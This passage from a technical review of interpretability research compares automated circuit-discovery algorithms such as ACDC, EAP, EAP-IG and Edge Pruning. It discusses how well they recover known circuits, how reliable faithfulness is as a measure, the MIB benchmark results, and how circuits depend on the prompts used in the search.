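|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Normal and counterfactual | KL divergence or a task measure | Threshold τ | Order of testing |
| Subnetwork probing | Normal and counterfactual | KL divergence | Price λ of keeping a part | Training settings |
| Edge Pruning | Normal and counterfactual | KL divergence | Target share of edges to remove | Rounding cut-off, training schedule |
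| EAP | Normal and counterfactual | A task measure; KL divergence fails | Number of edges | None beyond these |
| EAP-IG | Normal and counterfactual | KL divergence or a task measure | Number of edges | Blending steps, rule for selecting edges |
| JuntaLearner | Normal and counterfactual | Logit difference | Number of heads | Sizes of the sets, share of later heads held fixed, necessity or sufficiency |
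| MechRL | Normal and counterfactual | A task measure for the first ranking, then KL divergence | Margin below the highest possible faithfulness | Training behaviours, number of candidate edges |
| S³martCirc | Normal, with correct answers | KL divergence and accuracy, with a weight between them | A penalty during training | Length of each training stage |
| CircuitKIT | A dataset; the library can generate counterfactuals | Built in for standard tasks | Share of the model to remove | Which algorithm to run, how to alter the prompts |

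## Do the algorithms recover the right circuit?

Researchers can judge an algorithm's circuit in three ways, which do not always give consistent results. They can compare it with a circuit that people found by hand, run the algorithm on a model built to contain a known circuit, or measure how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

### Comparison with manual circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already analyzed by hand. In their main result, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. The manual study had already found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

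For this comparison, the team had to use some judgement to turn the manual study's diagram into a list of edges. Where the diagram connected two groups of parts, they connected every member of one group to every member of the other. The manual circuit also included all the early connections into the queries of certain attention heads. These would have made up more than half of the list, so the team included only those from early MLPs. The final list has 262 edges, of which ACDC found about 26%. The count alone does not establish whether the other 194 edges matter to the model or whether the manual study included too much.

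A single run also shows little about how the algorithm does at other thresholds. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each algorithm at many settings and recorded its true positive rate, the share of the manual circuit's edges that it keeps, and its false positive rate, the share of all other edges that it keeps. The 68-edge circuit has a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 0. A lower threshold usually raises both. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for an algorithm that separates the two kinds of edge perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing.

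The table gives the areas for runs with KL divergence and counterfactual activations. HISP is an older pruning method that ranks nodes with a gradient score much like EAP's.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation strings | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |

ACDC comes first in all three rows, but its lead depends on the measure. When each task's own measure replaced KL divergence, ACDC's area fell to 0.589 for IOI and 0.461 for Greater-Than, where both other methods did better. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the task's own measure, so a single threshold can give a circuit with no false positives even where the algorithm does badly across the full range of thresholds.

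A large area under the ROC curve can also be misleading, because so few edges belong to any circuit. For Greater-Than, a false positive rate of 1% means about 320 wrongly included edges, which is more than the manual circuit contains.

ACDC had particular trouble with the negative name movers, the two IOI heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. At a threshold of 0.0575, it found nine heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit, but missed both negative heads. At 0.004, it found them, along with several heads that the manual study had not reported. When it used the logit difference, it did not find them at any threshold. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, so a search that keeps only parts whose removal lowers it will delete the head. Conmy and colleagues see this as a weakness of every method that optimises a single measure.

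They also warn that the manual circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. For example, Heimersheim and Janiak manually found a circuit for Python documentation strings in a four-layer model and listed eight heads. ACDC recovered five of them in a circuit of 34 edges. Two of the three it left out turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and the third was a minor supporting head that appeared in larger circuits. ACDC also kept a head that was not on the list, which Heimersheim and Janiak later added because it improved performance. In a strict comparison with the original eight heads, all of these differences would count against ACDC.

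Conmy and colleagues also measured how well the circuits do the task.

| Circuit for Python documentation strings | Edges | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Manual, only the connections thought to matter | 37 | −1.6 |
| Manual, all connections between the eight heads | 464 | −0.62 |
| ACDC with KL divergence | 34 | −1.7 |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |

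The 34-edge ACDC circuit closely resembles the 37-edge manual one, and both have a negative logit difference, so on average they favour a wrong answer. Heimersheim and Janiak could not have noticed this because they had no software for testing individual edges. The 98-edge circuit comes much closer to the full model, although at least 61 of its edges would count as errors if the manual circuit were the standard. However, the manual study showed that one head does two different jobs at two token positions. ACDC could not show this because the graph it was given did not separate positions.

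Syed and colleagues used the same three manual circuits to compare EAP with ACDC. EAP had the largest area for two behaviours, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest for the third. This surprised the team, since EAP only estimates the effects that ACDC measures directly. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had an EAP score above 0.25 or below −0.25. Syed and colleagues repeat the warning about imperfect manual circuits. An algorithm would be most useful for behaviours that people do not yet understand, but the team points out that nobody can run this test on those behaviours.

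A more basic problem with overlap is that a circuit can share most of its parts with the manual one and still lack a connection that everything else depends on. If information has to pass through ten edges in a row, a circuit with only nine of them transmits none of it. Hanna and colleagues, who developed EAP-IG, found this problem when they compared the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG with circuits that earlier studies had found. Both methods recovered most of the same nodes, but EAP's circuits were less faithful.

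Low overlap can be just as misleading. In the toy model with duplicate parts A and B, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} share only one of their two parts, but both reproduce the full output. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness. Bhaskar and colleagues judged Edge Pruning on faithfulness and size, and report that its GPT-2 circuits had less than half as many edges as those found by earlier methods and were just as faithful.

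### Models built to contain a known circuit

Researchers can avoid relying on circuits found by hand by building a model whose circuit they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short human-written program into transformer weights without any training. Every step of the program has a known place in the model.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two Tracr models, one that computes the share of items so far that are the letter "x" at each position in a list, and one that reverses a list. Their circuits have only 10 and 15 edges. When ACDC replaced removed activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning also recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly.

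When ACDC used activations from other inputs instead, the areas under its ROC curves were 0.679 and 0.200. To get even these scores, the team had to randomise the vectors that encode each item's position in the list, because these vectors are normally the same in both inputs.

Zeros probably work so well here because a compiled model does not use most of its parts on a given step, and a zero in it means "no information". The perfect scores did not carry over to GPT-2 Small, where switching from counterfactual activations to zeros lowered ACDC's area on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539. A Tracr test can show that an algorithm is implemented correctly, but the models are too small and tidy to show how well the algorithm will work on a language model.

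In 2024, Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of models meant to be more realistic. They start from a known program but train the transformer, using an objective that makes chosen parts carry out the program's steps and discourages other parts from affecting the answer. The weights therefore come from training, as in an ordinary model, while the circuit is still known. But the researchers choose where each step goes, and nothing forces a language model trained only to predict text to divide its computation so cleanly.

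In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten InterpBench models and four behaviours in pretrained language models. They found that a known circuit does not always come with a definite list of edges. InterpBench specifies which nodes to keep, and keeping a node preserves everything it sends to later parts of the model. To get the same computation in a graph of edges, they had to include every outgoing edge from those nodes, which increased one model's circuit from 30 edges to 587.

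They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-masking version of subnetwork probing (Edge-SP) on each model, with 30 random seeds per method and circuits the same size as the known one. On 100 new prompts, they measured agreement, which is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The known circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% on every model, and matched or beat the known circuit on all ten. EAP's averages were usually above 95%, but fell to 59% on one model and 26% on another.

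EAP-IG's 30 runs produced 30 different circuits on nine of the models and 25 on the tenth. At most one of these circuits per model can be identical to the known circuit, yet nearly all of them agree with the model's answers at least as well as the known circuit does. Many may share the edges that contribute most to those answers, since the expansion from 30 edges to 587 probably added some that contribute little. Even so, high agreement with the model's answers was not enough to identify the circuit its designers had built in.

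### Faithfulness on shared tasks

Faithfulness is the only one of the three tests that needs no known or manual circuit, so researchers can apply it to any behaviour. It still needs a control, because a search that optimises faithfulness may score well just because it is free to choose which parts to keep. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running the same searches on a small model with scrambled weights, which has no circuit for the behaviour. HISP and subnetwork probing still improved their scores when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing also did so to some extent with counterfactual activations. The team thinks this suggests that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

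Comparing algorithms on faithfulness also requires everyone to use the same prompts, measures and circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues created MIB for this purpose. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes MIB's design and reports the results of a competition based on it. The circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses only the eleven combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of questions correctly.

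Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. Entrants develop their methods on public prompts, then upload either scores for all parts of the model or nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of it. The organisers test these on hidden prompts, which for IOI use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones.

MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and derives two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Three circuits of evenly spaced sizes with faithfulness 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 would have the same CPR as three that match the model exactly, because their average is 1.0. Their CMD would be worse, because their average distance from 1 is 0.33. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model answer correctly, and CMD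 to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit part of the 2025 competition:

- One team combined algorithms. Its hybrid version averages the scores of EAP, two forms of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores.
- Another improved the step from scores to circuit. It discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of prompts, reserved a share of the places for edges that help the right answer, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation program.
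- The remaining team scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table covers the three combinations for which the hybrid method has results. All methods in it used counterfactual activations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 (CMD / CPR) | IOI, Qwen (CMD / CPR) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD / CPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
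| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.7 on each of these, so all five methods do better than chance. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, their CMDs are nearly the same. The hybrid has the best CPR throughout, but its value of 2.43 on that task means its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they perform the task well but don't match the model's behaviour closely.

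Results on one model did not reliably predict results on another. The path-scoring method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen. The improved edge selection was among the best methods on most combinations, but on multiple choice in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly the best, and that the best choice depends on the score. They did not compare running times, and the hybrid has results for only three of the eleven combinations and the improved edge selection for only nine.

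The benchmark also scores each method on how well it recovers the known circuit in an InterpBench model (higher is better). This ranking differs from the ranking by faithfulness. EAP with average activations scored 0.78 and EAP with counterfactual activations 0.73, although the version with averages had the worse CMD on all eleven combinations. Some of that CMD gap is expected, because the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual activations. But EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 0.71, below plain EAP, despite matching or beating it on CMD in eight of the eleven combinations. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single InterpBench model, but it doesn't support the idea that the most faithful method is also the best at finding the true circuit.

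### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can be trusted to choose between two finished circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from keeping more of the model. They measured faithfulness as the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, so higher is better. As an independent check, they measured agreement on another 100 prompts, always replacing removed activations with activations from other prompts. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit completed the year correctly. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness scored lower on this check.

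To judge how good the available circuits were, the team used four published manual circuits as references and had each algorithm return circuits of the same size. This allows a direct comparison between manual and automated localisation.

| Behaviour | Manual circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
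| Python documentation strings | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Three-letter acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

On IOI and acronyms, the manual circuit is better than every algorithm's average output. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG and Edge-SP do as well as the manual circuit. On documentation strings, three algorithms are slightly better than the manual circuit, but no circuit of that size reproduces much of the behaviour. The comparison fixes the number of parts at the manual circuit's size, so it does not show whether an algorithm could reach the same agreement with fewer parts. It also limits each run to 30 minutes and Edge-SP to 300 training updates, which may explain some of the low scores.

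The team first tested faithfulness on altered versions of each manual or known circuit, swapping anywhere from one part to 75% of the circuit for parts from outside it. When activations from other prompts replaced the removed ones, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four language-model behaviours, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench models. These errors come from the evaluation itself, since no search algorithm chose the circuits.

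They then compared circuits that the algorithms had returned, pairing only those from the same method and task. The rates for the four language-model behaviours were higher.

| Method | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

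On the InterpBench models, with activations replaced by those from other prompts, the misranking rates ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for Edge-SP. Using another measure instead of KL divergence did not help much. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the language-model pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%. Across the three kinds of activation replacement, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

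Most of these mistakes are small. In the first column of the table, the circuit that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher had on average between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points less agreement than the other. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a single changed answer changes agreement by a third of a point on most of these tasks, so some of the misrankings might disappear with different test prompts. In the experiment with altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked language-model pairs differed by five points or more. Large losses are more common with zeros. For altered Greater-Than circuits, faithfulness with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

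It is also unclear which circuit is worse. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives 49% and 51%, and another gives 90% and 10%. KL divergence strongly favours the first because its probabilities are very close to the model's, while agreement favours the second because it gives the same answer as the model. The first circuit is more useful for explaining why the model is nearly undecided. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results show that selecting for faithfulness can favour a circuit that reproduces fewer of the model's answers, but they don't show that this circuit uses the wrong mechanism.

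They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which then compute something different than in the full model. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with the replaced inputs. To test this, the team selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on new prompts and agreement differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the removed signals to their normal values in both circuits and measured faithfulness again. They tried up to 50 random selections, from 80% of the possible groups of signals down to 5%, and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on new prompts.

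This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring 5% of the groups was enough, typically the excluded inputs to one node. The result supports the explanation, though 50 attempts per pair gave the procedure many chances to succeed. Applying the same procedure to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would show how easily restoring signals can reverse any close ranking.

Geng and colleagues present the restoration as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a new score. Choosing which signals to restore requires knowing in advance which circuit is better. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself, so a circuit could be credited with computation done outside it. They suggest that future search algorithms should record which outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the parts that send them belong in the circuit. They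 leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing the inputs it normally receives.

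## How much does the circuit depend on the chosen prompts?

Search algorithms usually combine the results from many prompts into one score for each edge. This assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. If it handled half of them differently, the search would still return a single circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. If box D holds a key and box C a rose, the right answer for box D is "key". In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list. The team used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model could not do. Unless stated otherwise, they scored edges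 with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%.

### Two tasks in one circuit

The team first mixed two tasks on purpose. They searched for circuits on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, or 300 from each, then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task. The table gives the results for addition and entity binding in Llama.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
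|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model seems to use different parts for the two tasks. But the mixed circuit is faithful to both, and a researcher who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. The mixture is visible in the circuit's edges, of which 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

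The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair that the team tested with EAP-IG. In GPT-2 Small, the sequence completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone.

With plain EAP, two of nine combinations were exceptions. In Llama, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it almost lost the second task. In the other exception, each of the two separate circuits already worked partly on the other's task. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that merging can happen without lowering faithfulness. The size of the circuits probably helps. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which is plenty for two mechanisms.

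### Variants of one task

Prompts for a single task may call on different mechanisms. This is a more realistic problem than mixing addition with entity binding, which researchers rarely do by accident. To look for it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for example by using three people in an IOI sentence instead of two. Others changed the wording or the position of the answer, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X".

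They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. For a circuit from variant i tested on variant j, they calculated the shortfall

Δ = f(circuit j, prompts j) − f(circuit i, prompts j)

where f is faithfulness. They counted a failure if Δ was larger than a margin for chance. To set the margin, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's faithfulness on its own variant varied. They compared only variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

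| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues regard the last column as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven pairs compare names with letter labels in IOI, one pair for each model. Another compares IOI sentences about three people with sentences that have extra text in the middle. The other three compare questions about the last position in a list of eight objects with questions about another position.

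Some of these failures are small. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position recovers 0.96 of the model's behaviour on questions about the third. This counts as a failure because the third position's own circuit scores 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. For the fourth position, the shortfall is 5.9 percentage points, against a margin of 5.3. In both pairs, the opposite direction fails by much more, 54 and 30 points.

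The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one variant's mechanism may include the other's or partly overlap with it. Some prompts may also lead the search to a better circuit. In their IOI results for GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on sentences that begin "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52. It also beat the variant's own circuit on three of the five other variants. This could happen because EAP-IG only estimates the effect of each edge, and its estimates may be more accurate on some sentences than on others.

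The margin for chance covers the choice of test prompts, but it also needs to cover the choice of search prompts, which has a large effect on which edges the search selects. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Most of the difference between two variants' circuits could therefore come from the choice of search prompts rather than the change of variant.

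### Sorting the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before the search, so that each group gets its own circuit. They call this Data-driven Circuit Discovery. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marks to 20 numbers.
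4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The program receives prompts without task or variant labels. When the team gave it prompts from several tasks, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, it sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts into seven groups. The circuits from these groups worked on one task and scored near zero on most prompts from the other. As a control, the team divided the same prompts into random groups of the same sizes, and their circuits worked on both tasks.

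The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the program put the two variants mostly into different groups. The circuits from these groups divided the test prompts clearly by variant in four of the seven cases, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, the program's groups did not divide the prompts consistently more clearly than random ones.

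Prompts that the program puts in separate groups may still share a mechanism. On sequence completion in GPT-2 Small, it put most prompts with the shortest pattern into a group of their own, even though the circuit for each of the three pattern lengths also works on the other two. The program groups prompts by their edge scores, which can differ for reasons that don't affect whether a circuit works.

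People also had to choose the number of groups in the tests within a task. The automatic rule tended to produce about ten groups where there were only two or three variants, so the team set the number to match the variants they had written. A researcher with unlabelled prompts would not know this number and would also have to work out what the prompts in each group have in common. Rai and colleagues expect that some groups will be hard to describe simply.

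### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating two circuits for the same mechanism as two different mechanisms. They kept the task and sentence structure fixed and changed only how common the words were.

Their task is to copy a target word from a prompt that has five words, the target, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The team used five models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models released in 2023 whose training text is public. They counted how often each word occurs in that text and set up four conditions, each using words from a different frequency band. All the words were in lower case, and each condition had the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition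 sampled words from all four bands according to their natural frequency. The team ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

The circuits showed slight signs of specialising by word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was too consistent to attribute to chance. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. But a new sample of similar prompts could change the circuit almost as much as a new band did. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

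To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition's test prompts. From this they calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the added edges raise accuracy equally on all conditions, and a value near 0 means they raise it only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. The other models scored between 81% and 96%, with the lowest value in Pythia-70M, which is poor at the task. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

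It isn't entirely clear which edges this measure covers. The team defines condition-specific edges as those found in only one of the five conditions, and reports elsewhere that they contribute almost nothing. Yet the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore seem to include some that two, three or four conditions share, which would help more than one condition. The main result doesn't depend on this, because whole circuits also transfer well. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others.

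To check that the result did not depend on the exact threshold given to ACDC, the team tried the next threshold up and down. This changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 percentage points. They also replaced the whole residual stream at the last word with its value from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, models above 70 million parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. However, that layer is among the last four in all of these models, where the model may already have found the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model stores the answer in the same form for all bands than that it finds the answer in the same way.

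Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation between circuits to redundancy. As with the duplicates in the toy model, ACDC keeps only some of the routes that can do the same job, and a slight change in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach almost the full accuracy of a circuit. The edges shared by all five were not enough, and in Pythia-1.4B they reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. When the team kept every outgoing edge from the core's nodes, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 points, so a comparison that looks only at nodes could easily miss how much the edges vary.

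To check that the method would have found a difference if one existed, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised in training. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and that the memorised answers relied on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (an average transfer efficiency of −0.06). The method can detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these, though mechanisms in ordinary language models may be harder to separate.

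A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same Pythia models gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across the three bands matched for word length.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly measure the effects of different changes to the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the structure, while Rai and colleagues usually changed the structure or how much the model had to keep track of. The table compares examples from both. For each kind of prompt, the last column gives the score of the circuit found on those prompts, followed by the score of the other circuit on the same prompts. Overlaps from different models and methods are only roughly comparable.

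| Change in the prompts | Model | Overlap | Own circuit, then the other circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer or more common words when copying | Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Accuracy 0.88, then 0.86 on average |
| Two or three numbers to add | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | Faithfulness 0.93, then 0.93; and 0.90, then 0.90 |
| First or last of eight objects | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | Faithfulness 0.97, then 0.79; and 0.91, then 0.52 |
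| Names or letter labels in IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | Faithfulness 0.73, then 0.60; and 0.83, then 0.56 |

The two circuits in the second row, from Rai and colleagues, share little more than a third of their edges but work equally well, which is the pattern Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. The circuits in the third row share more edges but are worse substitutes for each other. Both studies therefore support testing circuits on each other's prompts instead of comparing their edges.

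In the last row, swapping names for letters changes the prompt's structure as well as its words. The prompt becomes "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", so "Person" appears four times and the model has to answer after it instead of after "to". This could explain why the circuits differ despite what looks like only a change of words.

The copying task also shows some one-way transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as a one-way failure. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. Size cannot explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because all their circuits keep the same share of edges.

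The two studies disagree about what successful transfer proves. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat it as evidence of one mechanism, but the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding also works on both kinds of prompt, and it appears to contain two. A circuit for rare words could in principle also transfer while containing two mechanisms. This is more plausible in Pythia-70M, where circuits keep about 31% of all edges, than in Pythia-1.4B, where they keep about 3%. Failed transfer is ambiguous too, because a model might carry out the same steps with different heads when the sentence changes. Neither study can rule this out, because neither explains step by step what its circuits compute.

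### Circuits for single prompts

Another way to avoid averaging over different mechanisms is to find a circuit for each prompt separately and compare them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for 1,000 prompts on each of six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes for each prompt, then built a task circuit from the nodes that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. They define "reuse" as the average share of a single-prompt circuit that is also in the task circuit.

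With EAP-IG scores, median reuse was 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. Relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers, gave 78.4% and 4.5%, respectively.

The high agreement between circuits whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks is weak evidence that they are specific to a task. Li and Subramani set each task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more with relevance patching, but only 0.7 points more with EAP-IG. The main reason is that the same MLP blocks appear in nearly every circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks,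 and a single-prompt circuit has about 23 nodes, so two circuits made almost entirely of MLP blocks must share most of them. When the nodes were neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt that task far more than removing another's.

This is consistent with the finding that the addition circuit fails at entity binding. Li and Subramani removed circuits to see what each task needs, and many tasks may need the same early or late MLPs. Rai and colleagues kept only the circuit to see whether it was enough, and they selected individual edges. The scoring method also had a surprisingly large effect. Circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

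Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a circuit that explains the model's response to one particular prompt, whether or not it belongs to a neat task. This requires a different measure of faithfulness. The usual formula divides by the difference between the model's scores on the normal and the counterfactual prompt, which is sometimes tiny for a single prompt. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the model scored −0.04, the model on the counterfactual prompt −0.16, and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives about 2.2, which is hard to interpret. Wu and Barez use

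NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − counterfactual|, 1)

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 when the circuit matches the model and falls towards 0 as the circuit deviates in either direction. Here the circuit deviates by 0.14, which is more than the denominator of 0.12, so the score is 0.

Wu and Barez found that a search on one prompt is noisier than a search on many. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, 1,000-edge circuits found on single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for a circuit found on the whole dataset. They attribute this partly to noisy gradients, which can give an edge a high score on one prompt by chance. Averaging over many prompts reduces this effect. The problem is worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or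 26% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do better than a random choice of edges.

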